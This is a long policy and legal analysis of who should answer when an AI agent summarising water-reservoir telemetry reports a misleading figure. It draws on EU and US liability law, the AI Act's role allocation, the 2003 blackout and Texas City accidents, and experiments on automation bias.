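The resident may find it hardest to prove that the report led to the control-room operator's decision. The European Law Institute notes that the directive lets national law decide whether software has caused harm when it only prompted a person to act. The institute cites guidance from 2020 that would treat foreseeable automation bias as part of how the software works, which would help the resident. If a court finds that the defective report helped cause the illness, the operator's failure to check doesn't reduce what the supplier owes the resident.

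### One bad report and two claims

Suppose the false figure of 80% has two results. A pump at one of the drained reservoirs runs dry and seizes, and the water company spends €300,000 replacing it. Pressure also drops in the pipes, contaminated groundwater gets in, and a resident falls ill and loses €5,000 in wages and medical costs.

| | The resident | The water company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | €5,000, plus pain and suffering if national law allows | €300,000 for the pump |
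| Claim under the directive? | Yes, for personal injury | No, because it is a company and the pump is professional property |
| Usual basis for suing the supplier | Strict liability for a defective product | The contract |
| Effect of a contractual limit on liability | None | It usually applies |

Under the directive, only people can claim compensation, not companies, and only for death or injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or loss of data that isn't used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a café owner who had to close for a day without water couldn't use it to recover the lost takings.

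The resident may prefer to sue the water company. The directive counts water, gas and electricity as products, so a company that delivers contaminated water could be strictly liable as its manufacturer. If the company and the agent's supplier were both liable, the resident could claim the full €5,000 from either. Whichever paid could then seek a contribution from the other under national law. The limits in their contract could matter again here, because the directive bars such limits only against the injured person.

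### The proposal the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for people who had to prove that someone was at fault. It would have let courts order AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*. In February 2025, shortly after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI rules at a summit in Paris, the Commission announced that it planned to drop the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that American opposition may have played a part. The notice of formal withdrawal appeared that October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission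 Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

The proposal would probably not have helped the water company recover the cost of the pump, even though it was open to companies as well as individuals. A recital excluded cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice and a person then decided what to do, which is how a read-only agent works.

Some members of the European Parliament want the proposal back. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which the Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in its AI Act. But that act mainly sets duties for AI providers and users, and does not itself give injured people a right to compensation.

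### American claims over software that gives wrong answers

In the United States, claims depend mostly on state law. An injured person can sue for negligence, by showing that the supplier failed to take reasonable care, or for product liability, which is strict in most states but traditionally covers physical goods. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the line between products and services as unsettled and agents as having features of both.

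A case about aviation charts is a good analogy for agents that aggregate readings. In 1964 an airliner crashed near Las Vegas, and its insurer blamed the crew's approach chart. The numbers on the chart were right, but two drawings at very different scales appeared to be at the same scale. In 1981 a federal appeals court treated the chart as a defective product. Ten years later the same court refused to treat a mushroom guide as a product after two readers ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. In that ruling, the court compared aviation charts to a compass and suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

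Recent rulings have extended product liability to some software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a claim proceed against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI over the app's design, but not over the ideas expressed in its conversations. The European Law Institute also cites a Los Angeles jury's finding that Meta and YouTube were liable for the design of their platforms. A utility's lawyers would therefore do better to argue that the agent's design hides missing readings than to argue that one sentence in a report was false.

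Two suits filed against OpenAI in 2026 concern wrong answers more directly. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor's allegation that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that parents allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping their daughter alive. These are only allegations, and both suits involve individuals who dealt with the chatbot themselves, not people harmed through a company's decision.

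Even when the supplier is partly at fault, a jury may shift some of the blame to the user. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, warns that this could reduce the compensation victims receive. It proposes that negligent users and the companies that deploy generative AI should each be liable for the whole loss, as manufacturers of defective products already are in Europe. If a jury assigned a percentage of the blame to a control-room operator, the operator would be in a version of Elish's moral crumple zone.

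A utility that has lost only money might sue for negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt successfully did against Air Canada. It would have to show that the supplier carelessly gave it false information for use in its business, and that it reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. A false accuracy figure in a sales presentation would support this claim better than the agent's report, because the utility's own system produced the report from the utility's own data. If the supplier knew the figure was false, the utility might have a claim for fraud. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) describes a Delaware ruling that false claims about a working AI product can amount to fraud, though the victims in that case were investors.

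### What supplier contracts leave the utility

The airline Delta's lawsuit against the security company CrowdStrike shows what the water company would face if it sued over its pump. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers. Delta cancelled thousands of flights and sued for $500 million. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reported that their contract capped CrowdStrike's liability and excluded indirect and consequential damages. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reported that the cap might be in the single-digit millions.

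Courts in most states apply an economic loss rule, which generally bars a company from suing for negligence to recover losses that its contract governs. Judge Ellerbe, who heard Delta's case in Georgia, rejected Delta's arguments against the rule, reasoning that two sophisticated businesses could have agreed on different terms. But Ellerbe let a gross negligence claim proceed because Delta alleged that testing the update on one computer would have exposed the error, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. Delta still has to prove this. A utility might make a similar argument if its supplier had never tested the agent on data with a missing station.

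Other contracts contain similar limits. An opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware quotes a contract between the companies Chatham and Milhaus that excludes consequential damages and caps most other damages at the fees due. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that under JPMorgan's terms, the client bears losses from an AI agent.

AI developers also ask customers to check the output. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms made customers responsible for deciding when output needs human review, and required them to acknowledge that factual statements in it might be false or incomplete. OpenAI's 2024 terms for individual users required them to evaluate output for accuracy, and limited OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 or a year's fees. A utility that skipped the required review would weaken its claim.

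If the water company's contract limited damages to one year's fees, it could recover at most €20,000 of the €300,000 it spent on the pump. It might get nothing if a court classed that spending as a consequential loss. The limit also weakens the argument that liability makes suppliers invest in accuracy. In the earlier example, five of the 500 customers would suffer a loss each year, and the supplier would owe them €100,000 instead of €500,000, so fixing the fault would take four years to pay for itself.

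*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises companies to assume that whoever deploys an agent will be liable unless the contract provides otherwise. A large utility could negotiate a higher limit on the supplier's liability for breaking a promise that is easy to check, such as stating the coverage in every report, but a small town probably couldn't.

The AI LEAD Act, a US bill that Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would help such a town. It would make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable between an AI developer and its business customers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says the bill would also let a deployer seek dismissal from a suit if the developer is available and able to pay. That is close to the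 pure supplier view. The bill was still in committee in mid-2026 and will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

### When the utility has shaped the agent

Suppliers can fairly object that they don't control everything in a report. The water company chooses the databases, may write some of the agent's instructions and sets the age at which a reading counts as stale. If the company sets that limit at 24 hours, the agent is following its instructions when it reports 80% from six-hour-old levels. The developer of the underlying model may not even know that anyone uses it to read reservoir levels. OpenAI has made a broader argument of this kind in a lawsuit over a mass shooting in Florida, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

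Under the new directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service becomes liable as a manufacturer itself. Unless product-safety rules set another test, a modification is substantial only if the original manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee it and it creates or increases a danger. A company might meet this test if it connected an agent sold for searching office documents to live reservoir levels and used its answers to decide where to send crews, but adding a thirteenth reservoir to the agent's list wouldn't qualify. The AI LEAD Act and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), a state bill, would similarly treat a deployer as the developer if it substantially changed or intentionally misused the system.

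These tests work better for a single change than for a long series of small ones. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the EU's product-safety guidance has this problem, because it assumes separate software updates while an agent's behaviour can change continuously. The directive partly solves the problem for liability. One of its recitals treats a substantially modified product as new from the moment of the change, even if the change came from continuous learning. But a court would still have to decide which of a utility's many edits to the agent's instructions was the substantial one.

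Making the supplier pay for everything could also make utilities less careful. A utility that expected full compensation might remove its old screens or stop testing the agent. Losses would then rise, and even careful customers would pay more than the extra €1,000 or so a year that full compensation adds to the €20,000 fee in the earlier example.

Defenders of the view can answer that a supplier can foresee the fault without foreseeing every use. Anyone who sells an agent to collect readings from remote sensors knows that some readings will fail to arrive. The supplier can make the agent report its coverage by default and warn a customer who sets a 24-hour limit. This answer is stronger against an integrator, which knows that its customer is a water company, than against the developer of a general-purpose model. It doesn't cover mistakes that only the utility could find. If the water company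 gave the agent a list of eleven reservoirs instead of twelve, the agent would accurately report 100% coverage of that list.

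## The view that each party answers for the part it controls

People who favour dividing accountability think that whoever could have prevented a fault most easily should answer for it. Only the water company can notice that it gave its agent a list of eleven reservoirs instead of twelve, so it would answer for that mistake. The integrator would answer for the agent hiding missing readings, because it is better placed to prevent that.

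### The cheapest way to prevent a fault

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider". Suppose an agent reports every hour but doesn't say when reservoirs are missing from its report. An operator could compare each report with the twelve levels on the SCADA screen, but at four minutes per check, this would take 584 hours a year. At €40 an hour, that would cost each company about €23,000 a year. The integrator could make the agent count its readings and print the total for a one-time cost of perhaps €5,000, so the integrator should answer for the missing count. But if the radios failed because the company hadn't replaced their batteries, the company should answer for that failure, because the integrator couldn't have prevented it and new batteries would have cost the company a few hundred euros.

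This approach avoids some unfair results of the other views. It doesn't make a town with four waterworks employees answer for a model it can't inspect, or a supplier answer for a customer's decision to treat day-old readings as current. It works only if everyone knows in advance who controls what, so its supporters look to laws and frameworks that assign roles.

### Providers and deployers in the EU AI Act

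The EU's AI Act divides duties mainly between an AI system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while the deployer uses it. For a reservoir agent, the integrator would normally be the provider and the water company the deployer. A water company that built its own agent would be both. The developer of the underlying language model has separate duties, which include telling integrators what the model can and can't do.

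If the agent counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act, its provider must manage its risks, test its accuracy, make sure it keeps logs, and write instructions that explain its limits. Article 14 also requires the provider to design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. Either party can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

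These duties fit the reservoir case fairly well. The company would answer for giving the agent a list that left out a reservoir, and the integrator for an agent that hides gaps. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

None of this applies to infrastructure yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU amended the act and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards meant to show providers how to comply were late. By October only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

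Even then, many agents may be exempt. Under Article 111 of the act, the rules don't apply to systems already in use before the start date unless someone significantly changes their design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private water company that installs an agent in 2027 could therefore run it for years without these duties, while a municipal one might have less than three years to make the same agent comply. If the supplier later replaces the agent's language model, someone will have to decide whether that is a significant design change.

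### Is a summarising agent a "safety component"?

The act treats AI in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity as high-risk only if it is a safety component. One recital gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example of such a component, which seems to cover the agent that told a supervisor that pressure in the eastern district was normal. However, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make this doubtful.

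Under the draft, an AI pressure sensor in a monitoring system is a safety component, while systems that are "merely supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented" are not. An agent that answers questions about average pressure looks informational. But the draft also treats a system as a safety component if it directly protects the infrastructure and detects situations that may lead directly to physical harm. A supplier that sells its agent to watch overnight for dangerous pressure drops would have a harder time calling it informational.

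The draft's electricity examples classify similar systems differently. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability, is high-risk. One that detects anomalies for a control-room operator to check is not high-risk, because it only "exists to enrich the decision-making process". Most aggregating agents would fit either description. The draft also states that providers can't take a system out of the high-risk class just by adding human involvement.

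In another example, a system warns a grid control centre of coming outages. The European Commission excludes it partly because a wrong warning would not create an outage. That reason covers false alarms, but the greater danger is that the system gives no warning and staff assume no outage is coming. The draft's stronger reason is that the system is one precaution among several and not essential for safe operation. The draft also tells providers to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. An agent used alongside a working SCADA screen is therefore less likely to count than one that has replaced the screen. However, the supplier has to classify the agent before selling it and may not know which screens the customer will keep.

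The July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was meant to narrow the definition. It excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of things like user assistance and efficiency, but it includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* calls this a consequence-based route and points out that it can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety. The draft's infrastructure chapter, written before the amendment, recognises only systems with a protective function. A reservoir agent could therefore fail the draft's test and still qualify under the act if its omissions put people at risk.

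Under the draft, a supplier couldn't avoid the rules by splitting the search and the writing between two agents, because the Commission would treat agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system. But the draft also narrows the rules to companies that a member state has formally identified as critical. A small town's waterworks may not be among them, and the same agent would then not count as high-risk there, even though it could leave residents without water.

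The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. Consultation closed on 23 July, and Secure Privacy, a compliance software firm, reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Under the draft, an agent that only summarises readings is probably not a safety component, but one that staff rely on to notice danger might be.

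### Automation bias and the two halves of oversight

For agents that do qualify, Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people overseeing the system to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, they argue that the act's division of duties doesn't match the causes of the bias. The duty to enable awareness falls only on the provider, which controls the screen design and the instructions. But research also links automation bias to workload, training and the working environment, which the deployer controls.

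Laux and Ruschemeier reject a narrow reading of Article 14 because the article requires oversight to be effective. On their reading, an integrator could not comply just by adding a pop-up that warns against over-reliance while the water company gives one operator two people's work. They also think it plausible that Article 26 gives deployers a matching duty for the causes they control, since staff must have the necessary training and support, but no court has yet decided this.

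Enforcement would be difficult in any case. An operator who accepts one wrong average may have been biased or may have had good reason to trust the agent. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that showing bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and that re-enacting those decisions in an experiment would probably cost too much, so they expect courts to rely on experts who study the records. If time stamps showed that an operator had closed each of 300 reports within two seconds, an expert could infer inattention, but couldn't tell from the time stamps alone whether the integrator's screen or the company's staffing had caused it.

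The division may also encourage too much caution. If a provider risks a fine when staff trust its agent too much, it has a reason to fill every report with warnings. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the deployer bears the cost when staff overcorrect. In the reservoir case, the water company would pay for each crew it sent to a reservoir that turned out to be full.

### The American framework of roles

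On 14 November 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a broader, non-binding framework of roles and responsibilities for AI in critical infrastructure, which it developed with its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. The law firm Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) summarises the framework, which addresses five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, owners and operators of infrastructure, civil society, and the public sector.

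DHS's framework encouraged developers to test their models for biases, failure modes and vulnerabilities, and infrastructure companies to monitor how AI performs in use and share the results with developers. It has no separate group for integrators. An integrator would probably count as an AI developer, alongside the firm that trained the model, although only the integrator decides how the agent handles a reservoir that is missing from the readings.

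The framework was voluntary from the start. The law firm Alston & Bird explained that it was meant to complement earlier federal measures, including President Biden's executive order on AI. WaterISAC, the water sector's security information centre, told utilities in *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024) that DHS intended the framework to be "a living document". But President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and DHS abolished the board that March in its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). A utility can still use the framework as a checklist.

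### Responsibility for each fault in the reservoir report

Neither scheme assigns individual faults, but the table does so for the reservoir agent, assuming that the water company owns the sensors and radios. It lists the duties that the divided view would require, only some of which current law imposes.

| Fault | Who could prevent it | Who could detect it | Who must report it |
|---|---|---|---|
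| A level sensor drifts | The company's maintenance staff, by calibrating it | Engineers who compare the level with the flow in and out | Engineers, to maintenance and the control room |
| Three radio links fail | The company, with fresh batteries and a backup link | Telemetry staff, from the age of the readings | Telemetry staff, to the control room |
| The agent reads a setpoint as a level | The integrator, if the company's tag list is accurate | The integrator, by testing against known levels | Whoever finds it, to the other |
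| The average leaves out three reservoirs | The integrator, by making the agent check coverage | The integrator, by deleting readings in tests | The integrator, to every customer |
| The text invents a level or omits an alarm | The integrator, with some help from the model developer | The integrator, by comparing the text with the data | The integrator, to customers and the model developer |
| A second agent repeats "80%" without the gap | The integrator, by keeping the coverage attached to the figure | Company staff who trace the figure to its source | Company staff, to the integrator |
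| Nobody sends a crew | The company, through staffing and training, and the operator, if a warning was visible | The shift supervisor, by reviewing the screen and the report | The operator and supervisor, to the company |

The integrator is best placed to prevent four of the seven faults, so dividing accountability by control would still leave much of it with the agent's suppliers. The model developer would bear less of it, because it could make its model better at mentioning gaps in the readings but can't know how many reservoirs a company has.

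Often one person can prevent a fault and another can detect it. Maintenance staff can recalibrate a sensor, but the engineers who study flows are more likely to notice that it has drifted. Without a duty to report, the engineers might learn to ignore that sensor while the agent kept including its readings in averages.

Control can also overlap. If the company labelled a setpoint as a measured level, the integrator could hardly be expected to know. But if the label was correct but unusual, the company might say that the integrator should have asked about it, and the integrator might say that the company should have explained it. Either could have prevented the mistake with one email, so it is not clear who is responsible under the cheapest-avoider rule, and the contract has to settle who checks the list.

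### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it can be hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. An AI agent that aggregates readings can create the same problem among companies.

Suppose the water company's contract lets a telecoms contractor take 48 hours to repair a radio link, and the contractor takes 30. The integrator has stated in its instructions that averages cover only reservoirs with current readings. The model developer has published the model's error rates. The company has trained its staff and requires the operator to compare the report with the SCADA screen at the start and end of each shift. The operator does so. The links fail an hour after the first check, three reservoirs drain overnight, and the agent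 reports 80% until morning.

Part of the town has no water even though every party has met its duty. The contractor assumed someone would watch the reservoirs during a repair, the integrator assumed staff would remember the instructions, and the company assumed two checks a shift were enough. Each assumption was reasonable only if another party did more than its duty required.

Sharma and Pursiainen warn that giving operational decisions to autonomous systems blurs responsibility among designers, operators and infrastructure owners. They also draw on "normal accidents", in which small disruptions spread through a tightly connected system until it fails. A read-only agent makes no operational decisions, but it connects the parties more tightly because a contractor's slow repair now changes what the operator reads.

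Better records would help if one party was at fault and investigators couldn't find out which, but in this case complete records would only confirm that everyone complied. Supporters of the divided view can reply that somebody set the duties badly, since a 48-hour repair time and two checks a shift plainly leave a gap. They are right, but the scheme as described gives nobody the job of comparing the repair time with the frequency of checks.

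Supervision is divided too. Under the July amendment, the EU's AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, but this arrangement excludes critical infrastructure. National authorities would therefore supervise a high-risk reservoir agent, while the AI Office would supervise the general-purpose model inside it. Each could conclude that the fault lay in the part the other supervises.

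### Joint liability

One answer is to extend the rule in the EU's Product Liability Directive that an injured person can claim the whole loss from any liable party. Suppose 100 residents fall ill and each loses €5,000. A court puts 50% of the fault on the water company, 40% on the integrator and 10% on the telecoms contractor, but the integrator is bankrupt. If each party owed only its own share, the residents would get €300,000 of their €500,000, whereas under joint liability they could recover all of it from the water company.

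They could also recover all of it from the contractor, whose own share was €50,000. Many American states have limited joint liability because of results like this, some by applying it only to defendants above a certain share of the fault. Supporters of joint liability answer that the contractor can at least insure itself or negotiate with the others beforehand, while the residents can't.

Joint liability gives every party a reason to care how the others perform, but it applies only if at least one party is liable. On the night when everyone complied, a negligence claim could fail against all of them, although residents in the EU might still have a strict product liability claim. Joint liability also does not settle who must explain the failure to the public, since an insurer can pay a claim without anyone explaining what went wrong.

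### A lead party

Another answer is to give one party the duty to coordinate the others. British construction law does this on sites with more than one contractor. The client must appoint a principal contractor in writing to plan, manage and coordinate safety during the work. The other contractors keep their own duties. If the client appoints nobody, the client must carry out the principal contractor's duties.

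A similar rule could make the water company the lead party for its agent unless the company appointed the integrator instead. The lead would keep the responsibility table, look for gaps such as the one between repair times and checks, and give the regulator a single account after a failure. The lead would answer only for gaps in the arrangement and for its own faults, which distinguishes this rule from the view that the utility answers for everything. The integrator would still answer for an agent that hid missing readings. A small town would probably prefer to appoint the integrator, but the integrator would then be investigating its own product.

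Large AI developers already have to divide responsibility in a similar way within their own organisations if they sign up to the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that they must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. If the same requirement applied to a reservoir agent, a water company couldn't name a lead engineer who had no access to the integrator's test results. But the code covers roles within one company, and a water company's lead engineer can't give orders to a supplier unless a contract allows it.

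### Duties for the handovers

The parties could also write duties that apply when data or responsibility passes between them. A party passing on a set of readings would have to state how many it expected, how many it had and how old they were, and the recipient would have to keep that information attached or explain why it was missing. On the night of the failed links, SCADA would pass on nine current readings out of twelve, and the agent could not lawfully report them as "80%" without mentioning the other three. A similar duty would require the contractor to tell the control room when a repair would leave reservoirs unmonitored.

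American grid companies have a model for agreeing on such boundaries. NERC lets registered companies share responsibility for a reliability standard if a written agreement specifies which company must meet each requirement. But a software supplier isn't normally registered, so a utility would have to put equivalent terms in its purchase contract.

The amended AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. If a water company turned an ordinary agent into a high-risk one, for example by changing its intended purpose, the company would become the provider. The original supplier would then have to cooperate, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the company access for testing.

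But the European Union exempted a supplier from having to cooperate or hand over the documents if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. An integrator could put such a statement in its standard terms, and a water company that later relied on the agent to watch its reservoirs would take on the provider's duties without any right under the act to the integrator's list of known faults.

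## Whether control-room operators notice wrong or missing readings

A contract can require the integrator to print on every report how many reservoirs it covers, such as "nine of twelve reservoirs", but that line helps only if the operator on shift reads it and doubts the average beside it. All four views depend to some degree on the operator doing this. Even if the supplier pays for the damage afterwards, the operator is still the last person who could have prevented it. Two well-documented accidents and a handful of experiments give some idea of how often people in that position notice a fault, though hardly any of the evidence comes from control rooms that use language models.

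### The alarms that stopped in August 2003

FirstEnergy's control room in Ohio received its last valid alarm at 14:14 on the day of the 2003 blackout. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the control system kept collecting mostly valid measurements, so staff could have found each later line failure by searching their screens. Nothing prompted them to search, because FirstEnergy had no alarm to warn them that the alarm program had failed. The table follows the timeline in the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*.

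| Time | Event | What reached the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:27 | The Star-South Canton line trips and reconnects | No alarm. AEP, a neighbouring power company, calls about it at 14:32 |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | The main alarm server fails, then its backup | Nothing. The system pages IT staff, who don't tell the operators |
| 15:05 | The Harding-Chamberlin line touches a tree and fails | No alarm |
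| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server and believe they have fixed it | Nothing. The alarm program is still frozen |
| 15:32 | The Hanna-Juniper line fails | No alarm. MISO, the regional coordinator, calls at 15:36 |
| 15:41 | The Star-South Canton line fails for good | No alarm |
| 15:42 | An operator tells IT staff that the alarms aren't working | The control room now knows |

That was 88 minutes after the last valid alarm. One operator's log does mention lost alarms at 14:14, but investigators couldn't tell whether the operator wrote the entry then or later.

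The control room had plenty of clues that its systems were failing. Remote terminals at several substations failed from 14:20, and scheduling staff noticed at 14:32 that totals on their screens weren't updating. Displays that normally refreshed every one to three seconds sometimes took as long as 59 seconds. Paper charts kept scrolling, but their pens drew flat lines because the computer had frozen on the last valid measurement. Investigators found no sign that anyone noticed the flat lines.

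FirstEnergy's operators also received information about the grid by phone. The operator who took AEP's call about the 14:27 trip had no alarm or log entry for it, and dismissed the information as wrong or irrelevant without checking further. Staff at a nuclear plant, at MISO and at the neighbouring grid organisation PJM also called. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that the operators discounted what these callers told them because they were relying on a picture of the grid that they did not know was outdated.

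MISO should have been an independent check, but its main analysis tools were effectively unavailable from 12:15 to 16:04 because of a separate problem. To fix an error, an analyst there had switched off the trigger that ran MISO's grid model every five minutes, then forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch. Colleagues discovered this at about 14:40. The model still didn't solve, because it treated a failed line as working, and a MISO operator mistakenly confirmed that the line was in service.

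The FirstEnergy accident shows that trained staff can assume for well over an hour that nothing is wrong because no alarms are sounding, even while other people are telling them about problems. Operators may find it harder to notice that an AI agent has lost part of its data, because the agent will keep producing reports that look normal.

But one accident can't show how often operators fail to notice bad readings. Investigators studied that afternoon because the staff missed the problem. When an operator sees a flat line on a chart and calls IT, nobody writes an accident report, so these reports leave out the cases where operators noticed.

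The findings of a review of human error also depend on where it stops. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) looked for causes in the decisions, actions and failures to act of individuals and organisations, and did not accept "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. Those individuals included IT staff as well as control-room operators. The IT staff knew that both servers had gone down. With one phone call at 14:54, eleven minutes before the Harding-Chamberlin line failed, they could have told the operators to start checking their screens by hand.

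### The falling level at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, staff at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a tower that separates liquid hydrocarbons. The tower was 170 feet (52 metres) tall, but its level transmitter measured only a five-foot span near the bottom. The night crew had filled the tower past the top of that span, and the day crew added more. The Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) compares the level on the operator's screen with the actual level in the tower.

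| Time | Level shown | True level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% of the span, or 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 | 88%, or 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 | 80%, or 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 13:04 | 78%, or 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

Liquid spilled over the top at 13:14, and the vapour exploded six minutes later. The Chemical Safety Board's *BP Transcript 1* reports that 15 people died and 180 were injured.

The false reading was convincing because it fell as the tower heated up, which is what the control-room operator expected the level to do. A separate alarm should have sounded at 7.9 feet, but it was broken, and its silence seemed to confirm that the level had dropped. A glass gauge on the tower could have shown the actual level, but it was too dirty to read.

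The only other way to find out was to compare the flow into the tower with the flow out of the unit. Liquid had been entering for three hours without leaving, but the two flows appeared on different screens, and the software didn't compare them. The same calculation would expose a stuck level sensor at a water company. Suppose a reservoir has a capacity of 6,000 cubic metres, and outflow exceeds inflow by 400 cubic metres an hour for six hours. The reservoir has lost 2,400 cubic metres, or 40% of its capacity. If the report still gives the level as 80%, as it did six hours earlier, the reading is wrong.

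Other people at the refinery knew more than the operator did. Staff had reported before the restart that the transmitter was inaccurate, and supervisors had postponed the repair. Technicians had begun testing the critical alarms the day before, but a supervisor told them there was no time and then initialled the form to say that the tests were finished.

The operator was also poorly placed to question anything. The operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 consecutive days, sleeping five or six hours a night, and was running three units alone. By BP's assessment, those units took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift even when nothing unusual was happening. The only supervisor who knew the unit had left at 10:47 for a family emergency, and nobody with experience of the unit took over.

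Texas City mainly shows the risk of an aggregating agent relying on the same source as the operator's screen. An agent reading that transmitter would have reported a level settling slowly towards 78%, and an operator who checked the report against the screen would have found that they matched. We can't tell from the accident whether an agent would have made things better or worse, though one that compared the two flows might have prevented the explosion. The accident also happened during a restart, when refinery accidents are several times more likely than in normal running, so it doesn't show how well operators read their instruments on an ordinary day.

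### How often people accept a wrong suggestion

Experiments can show what share of faults people notice, because the researchers know how many they planted. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave each of 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that the researchers had written themselves but presented as extracted by an AI. Participants had to decide whether each figure was correct, with the table in front of them. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of those had a wrong figure.

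People's success at correcting errors depended heavily on the type of error. They corrected 82% of figures with a wrong digit or similar slip, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% of figures that were in the right place but broke the rules for what should count. An agent makes this third kind of mistake if it averages nine reservoirs and reports the result as the company's storage when the average should cover twelve. Every number in the calculation is real, so only someone who remembers that there should be twelve can see the problem.

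The workers also rejected a correct figure when they didn't understand it. One table required them to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% accepted the right answer. They didn't slow down for errors either, spending an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones.

Beck and colleagues randomly varied three other things. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect. Neither did making the first three suggestions all right or all wrong, although people may not have recognised the wrong ones. The third change required some participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. The abstract describes this as a serious loss of engagement, but the effect was small, and overall accuracy was slightly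 higher with the extra work (68%) than without it (66%).

People who distrusted AI did better at the task than people who liked it, mainly because they let fewer errors through. This is a correlation, and it covers only the participants, fewer than half, who had taken a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, so the result doesn't imply that a utility should staff its control room with them.

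*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After answering, they received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

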